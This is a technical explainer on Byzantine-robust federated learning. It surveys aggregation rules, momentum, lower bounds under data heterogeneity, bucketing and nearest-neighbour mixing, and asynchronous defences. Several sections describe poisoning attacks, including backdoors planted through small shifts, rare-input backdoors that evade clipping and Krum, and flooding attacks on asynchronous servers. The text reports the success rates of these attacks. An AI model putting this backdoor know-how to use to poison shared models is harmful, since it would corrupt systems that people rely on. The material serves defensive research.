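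A server that tracks each client over time can tell whether there are attackers. When every client is honest, each one's long-run average approaches 1. When there are attackers, the 10s always come from the same 20 clients, and the other 80 average exactly 0. The median of the long-run averages is therefore close to 1 without attackers and 0 with them, which is correct in both cases.

Centred clipping starts from the previous round's combined result, but remembering only that result is not enough because it does not track individual clients. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, centred clipping also lost a good deal of accuracy to the attack from *A Little Is Enough* when clients sent plain gradients.

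### Momentum as a memory

Clients can keep the necessary history themselves. With client momentum, client $i$ sends a running average instead of its latest gradient:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round, its standard deviation eventually falls to 23% of that of a single gradient, or to 7% with $\beta = 0.99$. The honest updates move closer together, so attackers must shrink their shift in the same proportion to stay within the honest spread. The server then applies a robust rule to these averages.

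Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this works with any rule that meets their definition of robustness. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)},$$

which goes to zero with longer training. Attackers still slow training down. With 100 clients, 10% attackers raise the term in brackets from 0.01 to 0.11, so reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many rounds. The proof also requires smaller steps as $\beta$ increases, because older gradients come from older models.

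Variance reduction deals with those older gradients more directly. In the version Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, a client corrects its running average for the change in the model since the last round. The bound then falls as $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold improvement takes about 32 times as many rounds rather than 100. Their main experiments used ordinary momentum, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients with similar data. Momentum generally improved all the rules against both 2019 attacks, and centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

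### What momentum leaves unsolved

The proof assumes that the same clients remain Byzantine throughout. If the set can change every round, tracking individual clients reveals nothing, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound then applies to every algorithm. Xie and colleagues allow the set to change, so momentum's guarantee does not cover their full threat model. Momentum also requires clients to take part often enough to build up an average, which a phone that joins once cannot do. In asynchronous training, attackers can also flood the system by sending far more updates than their share.

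Momentum averages out noise, but it cannot remove lasting differences between clients' data. Ruan and colleagues proved that robust training with client momentum can still have an error that depends on these differences, however long it runs. In their experiments without attackers, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging when clients had similar data and computed each gradient on a single example, but it made almost no difference when clients had very different data and used batches of 64.

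In Ruan and colleagues' tests on uneven data, four of 17 clients attacked using label flipping, sign flipping or the method from *A Little Is Enough*. Client momentum improved the results in every case, although they remained worse than averaging only the honest clients. Xu, Fan and colleagues report less favourable results in the 2026 version of *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*. They compared client momentum with server momentum, where clients send plain gradients and the server averages the rule's outputs over time. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data and sign flipping, one server-side method beat its client-side counterpart by 5.91 percentage points with 20% attackers and by 6.65 points with 30%. On handwritten digits, two client-side methods did badly against the mimic attack, in which attackers copy a single honest client. Xu and colleagues attribute this to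 clients' running averages drifting apart when their data differ.

These results are compatible. Ruan and colleagues compared client momentum with no momentum, using batches of one or four examples, which left a lot of noise to remove. Xu and colleagues compared client momentum with another kind of momentum, using batches of 32 on CIFAR-10. The ranking also varied within Xu and colleagues' tests. One client-side method beat their proposed server-side method under sign flipping on digit data spread unevenly across clients. On CIFAR-10, when clients had similar data, client-side methods resisted attacks better than the older server-side ones.

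Server momentum has a more basic limitation. The server averages results that no longer identify individual clients, so the lower bound for methods without client histories still applies if the rule itself ignores client identities. Xu and colleagues' additional tests on handwritten digits are consistent with this. Even with their server momentum, Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all collapsed under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Against inner-product manipulation, the trimmed mean and Bulyan collapsed again, while Krum did no better than guessing for about 700 steps and then reached only about 85% accuracy. Of the rules tested, only centred clipping achieved high accuracy against both attacks.

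### Why a well-trained model can carry a backdoor

Attackers who plant a backdoor want training to succeed, because good accuracy on ordinary inputs helps conceal the errors on inputs with the trigger. If one in 10,000 test examples contains the trigger, getting all of them wrong lowers test accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and if none do, the backdoor errors don't affect test accuracy at all.

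Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors with the same kind of small shift that they used to disrupt training. Of the 51 clients, 12 were malicious, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model labels as the attackers intended. The results on CIFAR-10, where the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, were as follows.

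| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

A server with no expected accuracy for comparison might not detect a loss of four to eight points. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by less than one point under the three robust rules, and the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of triggered images. Plain averaging again diluted the attack, but a stronger version planted a fully effective backdoor there too, with 95.6% accuracy on ordinary digits.

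A bound on the error of the average does not rule this out. It limits the total size of the error across all parameters but not its direction, so attackers can use whatever error it permits to build the backdoor. Honest training may not remove the backdoor either. In the earlier calculation, a bias moved the parameter only to $b/\mu$ because the loss pulled it back. Where a change affects only triggered inputs, the honest clients' loss is flat, so $\mu$ is zero and nothing pulls the model back. A converged model can still contain the backdoor, since the gradient of the honest loss can be zero with or without it.

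*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) connects backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model give a wrong answer. It proves that if such changes exist for a set of inputs, changing one layer's parameters can produce the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs without changing the model's answers on ordinary data. The required parameter change is at most proportional to the size of the input changes and to the square root of the number of targeted inputs. The proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are ordinary and targeted examples combined, which is a strong condition for a large dataset. The paper also shows that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, though a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

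### Backdoors on rare inputs

Some backdoors need no artificial trigger. Wang and colleagues used real but rare inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attackers labelled as trucks. Few honest clients hold such pictures with the correct label, so their training does little to correct the mistake. Across image and text tasks, the attack worked when only 0.5–1% of all clients were malicious. It weakened when honest clients also had some of the rare examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

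FLAME uses two defences that were already known, norm clipping, which shortens any overlong update, and added noise. Clipping counters an older backdoor attack in which a malicious client enlarges its update until it outweighs everyone else's in the average. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work by Sun and colleagues found that the two defences largely stopped this attack.

These defences did not stop the attack on rare inputs. Wang and colleagues' stronger version keeps each malicious model within a fixed distance of the shared one, so clipping has little to remove. In their tests on images and short texts, with an attack in one round out of ten, it got past clipping, weak noise, the geometric median, Krum and MultiKrum. Krum could make the attack stronger, because when it selects the malicious update it discards all the honest ones. Attackers who could change only their training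 data usually failed against Krum but got past clipping and the geometric median. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attacks defeat every defence.

More noise did suppress the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy on the whole test set and on ordinary aeroplanes, and lowered it further on correctly labelled Southwest planes. Krum also worked badly for honest clients with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues gave Southwest pictures to ten honest clients as well as to the attacker, Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW Airlines. Krum kept the backdoor out but rejected this client too, and the finished model was poor at recognising its planes. Without a defence, the model worked better for that client but contained the backdoor.

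## How much protection is lost when clients hold different data?

Krum rejected the honest client with the WOW Airlines pictures partly because of its own weakness, but no method can avoid such mistakes entirely. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and at most one of them is Byzantine. Nine have the loss $w^2/2$, which is smallest at 0. The tenth sends the gradients of $(w-10)^2/2$, which is smallest at 10. If the tenth client is honest, the right answer is 1, where the average of all ten losses is smallest, and if it is an attacker, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

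Larger batches and longer training do not help, because these messages contain no noise to average out. Tracking each client over time exposed the attackers in an earlier example, but it does not work here because the tenth client pulls towards 10 in every round whether or not it is honest.

### From the example to a general limit

Now let a share $\delta$ of the clients have their minimum at a distance $D$ from everyone else's. The right answer is $\delta D$ if they are honest and 0 if they are Byzantine, so every method is wrong by at least $\delta D/2$ in one case. When all clients are honest, the mean squared distance of their gradients from the average is $G^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$, which is 9 in the example. In terms of $G$, the squared error is at least

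$$\frac{\delta^2D^2}{4} = \frac{\delta G^2}{4(1-\delta)},$$

or 0.25 in the example, the square of 0.5. For these losses the gradient's length equals the distance from the minimum, so the same bound applies to the squared gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound of the same order, $\delta G^2$, for any algorithm, however many gradients it uses. The bound already applies when the server hears from everyone, and a node that moves on with a quorum may miss some honest clients' data as well.

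The argument assumes that a single number $G$ bounds the spread of honest gradients at every possible model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that no such number exists even for simple regression problems. In its example, one honest client has the loss $w^2/2$, and another has a constant loss because its data contain no information about $w$. The gradients are $w$ and 0, and their mean squared distance from the average is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $|w|$ grows.

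They therefore use a more flexible measure, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the spread grow with the average gradient. Honest clients satisfy it if, at every model $w$,

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla \ell_i(w) - \nabla \ell_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla \ell_H(w)\|^2.$$

Here $H$ is the set of $h$ honest clients, $\ell_i$ is client $i$'s loss, and $\ell_H$ is the average of the honest losses. The two clients in the regression example satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

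$G$ covers the disagreement between clients' gradients that remains at the joint minimum, where the average gradient is zero. In the first section's example, the two clients have losses $w^2/2$ and $9(w-10)^2/2$. Their gradients at the joint minimum are 9 and −9, so $G$ must be at least 9. $B$ covers differences that grow with the average gradient, which can arise when some clients' losses are much steeper than others'.

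### The breakdown point falls below one half

When clients have similar data, robust training can in principle tolerate any share of attackers below one half. Allouah and colleagues proved that under (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity no algorithm can guarantee any limit on its error once the Byzantine share reaches

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The breakdown point is therefore one half for $B=0$, one third for $B=1$ and one sixth for $B=2$. Among 100 clients, at most 49, 33 and 16 attackers can be tolerated, respectively.

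A simplified version of the proof needs only six clients. Four have constant losses, the fifth has its minimum at 0 and the sixth at 1,000. One of the last two is Byzantine, and the right answer is the other's minimum, but the server cannot tell which is which. Moving the two minima further apart makes the error arbitrarily large. Although five of the six clients are honest, the four with constant losses provide no information about this parameter, which leaves one honest client against one attacker. If that honest client's gradient is $a$, the average over all five honest clients is $a/5$, and their mean squared difference from it is $4a^2/25$, four times the squared average. So $B = 2$, and one attacker in six is exactly the breakdown point.

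A few attackers can thus be dangerous when few honest clients have relevant data, such as when only two clinics treat a rare disease.

Below the breakdown point, some error is still unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues' lower bound on the squared gradient is

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

With 100 clients and $B=2$, going from 10 attackers to 16 increases the bound from about $0.06\,G^2$ to $G^2$, a factor of 16. With $B=0$, the same change less than doubles the bound.

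$G$ and $B$ are hard to determine for a real network. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that $B^2$ need not exceed $2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the highest curvature of any honest client's loss and $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of their average loss. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, this bound is $B^2 = 19$, which gives a breakdown point of one in 21. The true $B$ may be smaller, and training can then tolerate more attackers.

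### How close do actual rules come?

The coefficient $\kappa$ from the comparison of aggregation rules measures how far a rule's output can be from the honest average, relative to the honest spread. Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with such a rule reduces the average squared gradient to at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

provided that $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With the smallest possible $\kappa$, which is $f/(n-2f)$, this matches their lower bound apart from a constant factor. Real rules have a larger $\kappa$. For 100 clients and 10 attackers, Krum's is at least about 1.2, so its guarantee requires $B$ to be below about 0.91. The limit that applies to every method at this share of attackers is 2.83.

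Two later papers give lower bounds on the error for a given $\kappa$. According to Ruan and colleagues, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved a bound of order $\kappa G^2$ for $B=0$ in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. Ruan and colleagues extended it in April 2026 to $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, which holds with or without client momentum. For $\kappa = 0.2$, the bound is of order $0.2\,G^2$ when $B=0$ and $G^2$ when $B=2$. Their proof uses an artificial rule that makes a controlled error in every round, within the limit that $\kappa$ permits. No better guarantee can therefore be derived from $\kappa$ alone, but the median or Krum may still do better on real data.

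A model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once can avoid the lower bounds. All honest gradients are then zero at the same parameters, so $G = 0$. As training approaches those parameters, honest updates shrink and become more alike, which makes attackers easier to recognise. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then converge to the exact optimum if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is the constant in their definition of robustness. Even with $c=1$ and 10% attackers, $B$ would have to be below 0.41. Some limit on $B$ is necessary, because $G$ is also zero in the example with six clients. Karimireddy and colleagues consider $G = 0$ typical of realistic deep learning, but a larger model does not help when clients label identical inputs differently.

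### Averaging updates before filtering them

Many robust rules do worse than the lower bounds require because they estimate a typical update, and there may not be one when clients hold different data. Suppose nine honest clients each send a one-parameter update, five sending +1 and four sending −1. The average is 1/9, but the median is 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to bring the updates closer together before a robust rule sees them.

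1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of $s$ updates each and averages each bucket.
3. It applies the robust rule to the bucket averages.

If the nine updates in the example are shuffled into three buckets of three, each bucket average is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. The median of the three averages is always 1/3 or −1/3, depending on the shuffle. Both are closer to the mean of the updates, 1/9, than the median without bucketing, which is 1. In general, with buckets of size $s$, the expected squared distance between the averages of two honest buckets is at most $1/s$ times the expected squared distance between two honest updates.

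Bucketing lowers the share of attackers that a median can tolerate, because one Byzantine update contaminates its whole bucket. If five of 25 clients are attackers and each bucket holds two updates, the attackers may contaminate five of 13 buckets, and the median still works because most buckets are clean. With buckets of three, they may contaminate five of nine and control the result. For the median to work, attackers must therefore make up less than a quarter of clients when buckets hold two updates, and less than a sixth when they hold three.

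In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues criticise random shuffling because an unlucky shuffle can weaken the defence even when clients compute exact gradients. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), is deterministic.

1. For each update, the server finds the $n-f$ closest updates, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of these $n-f$ updates.
3. It applies the robust rule to the $n$ averages.

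If the server allows for one attacker among the nine clients, it replaces each update with the average of the eight closest updates, including itself. The five updates of +1 become 0.25 and the four of −1 become 0, so the median is 0.25. An attacker's update can enter an honest client's average only if it is at least as close to that client's update as some honest update it displaces. The guarantee holds for any number of attackers below half of the clients. As with Krum, the server must set $f$, the number of attackers it allows for, and compare every pair of updates.

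Allouah and colleagues proved that NNM changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With one attacker among 100 clients, a rule's $\kappa$ falls from 1.2 to at most 0.18. With ten attackers, the formula gives $0.89(\kappa+1)$, which is lower than the original $\kappa$ only if that was above 8. The proof is therefore most useful when attackers are rare, and it does not explain the large gains in experiments where a quarter of the clients attacked.

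### An attack that copies an honest client

Attackers can also exploit differences between clients' data without sending false values. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all Byzantine clients copy the updates of the same honest client. No test of the updates' content can remove the copies without also removing the original. The attack gives that client's data too much weight, which does little harm when all clients have similar data.

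Karimireddy and colleagues ran their test on images of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and five attackers. For the uneven split, they sorted the images by digit and divided them in order among the honest clients, so that each had mostly one digit. The attackers all copied one honest client's updates, which raised that client's share of the updates from 5% to 24%. Each bucket held two updates.

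| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Plain averaging did best when clients held different data because it only gave one client extra weight. Krum returned a single client's update, so it learned from one or two digits at a time. Bucketing nearly restored the geometric median's accuracy, but Krum still did poorly.

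### Results against several attacks

*Fixing by Mixing* contains a harder test, also on handwritten digits, in which four of the 17 clients were attackers. Allouah and colleagues drew each client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, a common way to give most clients only a few of the ten digits. They used five attacks: mimic, label flipping, sign flipping, and strengthened versions of the two attacks from 2019. Each defence's accuracy against its worst attack is the most informative number, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

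| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Even the best combination lost 19 percentage points of accuracy. The loss in practice may be larger, because this figure is based on the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server might not stop training at that point.

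Bucketing looks much weaker here than in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, where it improved almost every rule against every attack. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% accuracy alone, 39.8% with bucketing and 81.3% with NNM. The attackers' share was slightly higher than in the earlier tests (24% instead of 20%), and the attacks were stronger. On CIFAR-10, with data split less unevenly and only two attackers among 17 clients, both kinds of median with bucketing reached only about 10% accuracy against the same attack, which is no better than guessing, while NNM did much better.

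NNM has limits too. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah et al.) tested it with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine sign-flipping attackers. Training failed once more than a quarter of the clients were attackers, whether NNM was combined with Krum, the trimmed mean or either median. In the theory, a breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$. The result is consistent with the theory but does not confirm that no method could tolerate more attackers, because rules with a larger $\kappa$ than necessary may fail before the theoretical limit.

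### Honest minorities

Critics often object that robust rules protect the majority by ignoring clients that differ from it. The definition of robustness requires this to some extent. In the example with ten clients, a robust rule must return exactly the gradient that nine of them send, because those nine may be the only honest ones. Training then ends at 0, and the tenth client has no influence even if it is honest.

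Ruan and colleagues cite a general 2025 result by Yang, Shi and Li that even when every client is honest, a rule that tolerates $f$ attackers among $n$ clients can have a squared error of at least $f/(n-f)$ times the clients' squared spread. In the ten-client example, $f = 1$ and the squared spread is 9, so this bound is 1, which equals the squared error from ignoring the tenth client.

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their attacker-free test with rare and common digits, this time giving each client only some of the digits. Plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The models trained with these three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have had the same imbalance for these models to score above 80%, because on an even mix of ten digits they would score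 at most about 30%.

The loss depends on the aggregation rule. Centred clipping, which discards no update, reached 98.8% in the same test. Bucketing raised the geometric median to 97.3%, the coordinate-wise median to 95.6% and Krum to 93.3%.

A server with trusted data of its own has evidence that the impossibility argument leaves out, but it may still suppress minorities. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose a method that turns each client's update $g$ towards a reference direction $r$. In their version for honest clients, the result is

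$$(1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|r\|}\,r, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-\cos(g,r)),$$

where $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The Byzantine-robust version takes its reference from a small, vetted dataset at the server, and Xiao and colleagues report that it withstands high shares of attackers on severely uneven data. But under this formula with $c = 1$, an honest update at a right angle to the reference loses its own direction entirely. A clinic whose patients do not resemble those in the server's dataset could be in that position.

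Personalised models offer a different answer: clients no longer all have to use the same parameters. In one common form, client $i$ takes the shared model $w$ and trains its own model $v$ to minimise

$$\ell_i(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v-w\|^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps $v$ closer to the shared model. Suppose a robust rule has ignored the tenth client and left $w$ at 0. With $\lambda = 0.25$, that client's own model ends at 8, much closer to its minimum at 10. Personalisation also protects the other nine. If an attacker has moved $w$ to 1, their own models end at 0.2. The impossibility argument does not rule this out, because each client knows that its own data are genuine and does not need the server to decide.

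Personalisation works less well for clients with little data, which have the most to gain from federated learning. A clinic with five relevant patients can fit its own model to them, but chance differences between the patients will distort the result. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the distortion but pulls the model back towards the shared one, which doesn't reflect the clinic's data. Other clinics don't benefit, because anything learned from these patients stays in the first clinic's model. Personalisation also doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, since local training on images without the trigger may leave it in place.

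Training a separate model for each group of similar clients would let small clinics learn from one another, but it would also make it easier for attackers to become the majority in a group. Six attackers are a small minority among 100 clients, but if they imitate five clinics with unusual patients and join their group, they outnumber the clinics.

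## How can late updates be used without letting frequent senders take over?

The aggregation rules described so far compare updates that many clients send in the same round. An asynchronous server applies each update on arrival, so it has no group to compare. A client's influence on the model then depends on how often it sends updates.

Suppose nine honest clients each send one update a minute and an attacker sends 21. The attacker is one of ten clients but sends 70% of the updates. This flooding also makes honest updates staler, because the model changes 29 times while an honest client computes its gradient, rather than the nine times it would if the attacker sent one update a minute.

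In *Weight for Robustness*, Dahan and Levy (2025) measure the Byzantine share of updates rather than of clients. The two shares are equal in synchronous training, where every client sends one update per round. They can differ in asynchronous training, because a few fast attackers can send most of the updates and many slow ones may send hardly any.

Differences in client speed can bias the model even without attackers if clients hold different data. For example, if one client has the loss $w^2/2$ and another has $(w-10)^2/2$, their joint loss is smallest at $w = 5$. But if the first client sends nine updates for every one from the second, the model settles near $w = 1$.

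When clients have the same kind of data and nobody attacks, staleness does little harm. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual proof, which compares the real model with an imaginary one that receives each gradient as soon as a client starts computing it. The two models differ by at most $n-1$ gradients, however long training runs, because each client has only one gradient in progress. The proof fails under flooding because the imaginary model also receives the attacker's updates and may be just as bad as the real one.

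Kardam, Zeno++ and AFLGuard evaluate each update individually. Other methods limit how much any one client can contribute, whatever it sends.

### Collecting updates in buffers

Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, proposed BASGD, which again gives the robust rule a group of vectors to compare. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, means training with gradients from random batches.) The server keeps $B$ buffers and assigns each client to one of them.

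1. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the running average in that client's buffer and immediately sends the client the latest model.
2. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the $B$ averages and takes one step.
3. It empties the buffers and starts again.

With 15 clients and five buffers, each buffer serves three clients. An attacker can send a thousand gradients, but they all go into the same buffer, and the median of the five buffer averages tolerates two bad ones. The attacker can still dominate its own buffer. If it sends 98 gradients while the two honest clients there send one each, its gradients make up 98% of that buffer's average. Several attackers may be assigned to different buffers, so a server that uses the median needs $2f+1$ buffers to tolerate $f$ attackers.

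Using more buffers makes the server wait longer before each step. With one buffer per client, it must receive a gradient from every client before each step, as in synchronous training. With fewer buffers, a fast client can stand in for the slow ones that share its buffer. If all the clients of one buffer stop responding, the model stops changing. So when no step has taken place for a fixed interval, the server discards all stored gradients and spreads the clients that did respond evenly over the buffers. This requires at least $B$ responding clients. It also lets attackers who share a buffer waste other clients' work by staying silent until the interval ends.

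Yang and Li argue that a server without its own data has to limit how often it changes the model, because frequent senders could otherwise defeat it easily. They also propose BASGDm, a variant in which clients send momentum instead of plain gradients, designed to resist the two attacks from 2019 as well.

Their guarantees treat a client as Byzantine if its delay exceeds a chosen limit. A server with 11 buffers and the median tolerates five Byzantine or overly slow clients in total, so with five honest stragglers it could not tolerate any attackers.

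The more general of their bounds on the squared gradient is very loose. It includes an error that does not shrink with training and that, with just enough buffers, is of the order

$$f\,d\,M\sigma,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma$ measures the noise in honest gradients, and $M$ is an assumed limit on the length of the true gradient. The squared gradient cannot exceed $M^2$ anyway. For a model with a million parameters, the bound therefore provides no information unless the noise is less than about a millionth of $M$. A second theorem avoids the factor $d$. It shows that BASGD inherits whatever lasting error the robust rule has without delays, and that delays add only terms that disappear with longer training.

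The general bound also includes a lasting error caused by differences between clients' data. Yang and Li did not test this effect, because they divided the training data among 30 clients at random. Without attackers, BASGD was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary asynchronous training.

### Weighting clients by their number of updates

BASGD changes the model only when all buffers are full, while Dahan and Levy's server changes it each time a client sends an update. The server stores the latest vector from each client $i$ and the number $s_i$ of updates that client has sent. When a new vector arrives, the server replaces that client's old one, adds one to its count, and applies a robust rule to all $n$ stored vectors, weighted by their counts.

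The weights make sense because each vector summarises its client's whole history. After computing its $s$-th gradient, an honest client sends

$$d = g(x;z) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{s}\right)\bigl(d_{\text{old}} - g(x_{\text{old}};z)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the model it has just received, $x_{\text{old}}$ the one it used before, and $z$ a fresh batch of examples. If the model has not changed, this is simply the average of all the client's gradients so far. If it has changed, the client corrects its old average, as in the variance reduction described earlier, by computing the new batch's gradient at both models. This doubles the computation per update. The server also sends out a running average of past models, so that one model differs little from the next and the corrections stay small.

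The squared error of an honest client's vector then falls as $1/s_i$. Suppose three honest clients have sent 80, 10 and 10 updates, and one gradient has a squared error of 1. An equal average of their three vectors has a squared error of about 0.024. Weighting the vectors by update count reduces this to 0.01, the same as averaging 100 gradients.

The weighted median is the first value, in ascending order, at which the running total of the weights passes half of their sum. In the earlier example, clients reported 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100. If each client's weight is the number of updates it has sent, and those counts are 10, 30, 20, 10 and 30, the running total passes 50 at the third value, so the median is 1.1. If the attacker keeps reporting 100 and raises its count from 30 to 80, the weights sum to 150, the four honest clients account for only 70, and the median jumps to 100.

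Like the ordinary median, the weighted median can have a large error even when attackers send few updates. Dahan and Levy reduce this error with a trimming step.

1. The server computes a weighted median, either coordinate by coordinate or geometric.
2. It sorts the clients' vectors by their distance from this point.
3. It keeps the closest ones until their weights add up to a share $1-\lambda$ of the total, counting the last one only in part if necessary.
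4. It returns their weighted average.

$\lambda$ is the assumed limit on the Byzantine share of updates. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and the original counts, the server keeps a weight of 70. It removes only the attacker's value of 100 and returns 1.043, the weighted average of the honest values. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it would also remove the honest value of 0.9 and return 1.067.

Dahan and Levy prove that if the starting rule's squared error is at most $c$ times the honest spread, the squared error after trimming is at most $60\lambda(1+c)$ times that spread, where $\lambda$ is the share of updates that attackers send. The new limit goes to zero as $\lambda$ does, but it can be lower than the original limit only if attackers send fewer than one update in 60. Trimming also raised accuracy in tests where attackers sent a far larger share, which the proof does not explain.

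After $T$ updates, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most the order of

$$\frac{D\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1+cn}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

plus terms that shrink faster, as $1/T$. In this formula $c$ belongs to the rule the server actually uses, $D$ is the width of the region in which the parameters may lie, and $\tilde\sigma$ combines the noise with the variation in each client's delays. The average length of the longest delay appears only in the faster-shrinking terms. If $cn = 10$, reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many updates as without attackers. Dahan and Levy describe this as the first guarantee for asynchronous training with Byzantine clients in which the error goes to zero.

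The result needs strong assumptions. The loss must be convex, which a neural network's loss is not, and all honest clients must draw their data from the same distribution. Each client's delay must stay within a fixed multiple of that client's shortest delay. The Byzantine share of updates must also stay below one half at every moment, which, read literally, requires the first two updates to come from honest clients.

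The last assumption does not hold in the opening example, where 70% of the updates were malicious. The server also cannot check the assumption, since it does not know which clients are Byzantine. It could cap the number of updates it accepts from each client per minute, but then it would lose the extra work of fast honest clients. The assumption does allow a majority of clients to be malicious, for example 60 of 100, provided that they send fewer than half of the updates.

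Dahan and Levy tested the weights on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, eight of them malicious. Weighted rules gave higher accuracy than unweighted ones, whether label-flipping attackers sent 30% of updates or sign-flipping attackers sent 40%. Ordinary momentum did about as well as their own version, which takes more computation. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues report that Dahan and Levy's published code rounds a 40% share down to one update in three, so the sign-flipping test may have been easier than stated.

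When clients have different data, weighting by update counts would cause the same problem as plain asynchronous training. In the example with minima at 0 and 10, the fast client gets nine tenths of the weight, so the model still settles near 1.

### Shrinking repeated updates

Throttle, which Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues propose, assumes no limit on the Byzantine share of updates. The server applies every update on arrival, but weights a client's first update in a round by $1/n$, its second by $1/q$, its third by $1/q^2$, and so on, where $q$ is a number above 1. A round ends when every client has reported at least once. The server then discards all gradients still in progress, sends every client the same model and resets the weights.

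A client's total weight in one round cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{q^2} + \dots = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1},$$

even if it sends infinitely many updates. For 25 clients, the cap is as follows.

| $q$ | Cap per client and round | Multiple of one first update (0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.04 | 251 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.8 |

A very large $q$ leaves only the first updates, as in synchronous training, while a $q$ near 1 approximates ordinary asynchronous training. The 25 first updates have a combined weight of 1, so one flooding client can outweigh all of them ten to one when $q = 1.1$.

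How much an attacker gains by flooding the server with updates depends on how often honest clients report. Suppose five attackers flood the server while 20 honest clients send six updates each. With $q = 1.1$, the attackers have about 40% of the total weight, however many updates they send. With $q = 2$, they have 20%, which is also their share of the clients. But if the honest clients send only one update each before the round ends, the attackers' share rises to 98% for $q = 1.1$ and 87% for $q = 2$.

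The server also limits the content of updates. It applies centred clipping to first updates. This method clips each difference separately, so the server can process the updates one at a time, whereas with a median it would have to wait for the whole group. From the second update on, the server only shortens vectors that are too long.

Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues prove that the squared gradient shrinks to a level that includes an error of the order

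$$\frac{f^2M^2}{(q-1)^2}\,\theta,$$

where $M$ is here an assumed limit on the length of every honest gradient. The factor $\theta$ is the number of rounds divided by the total weight of the updates, on a scale where the first updates of a round together count as 1. It equals 1 if nobody sends a second update and falls as clients send more.

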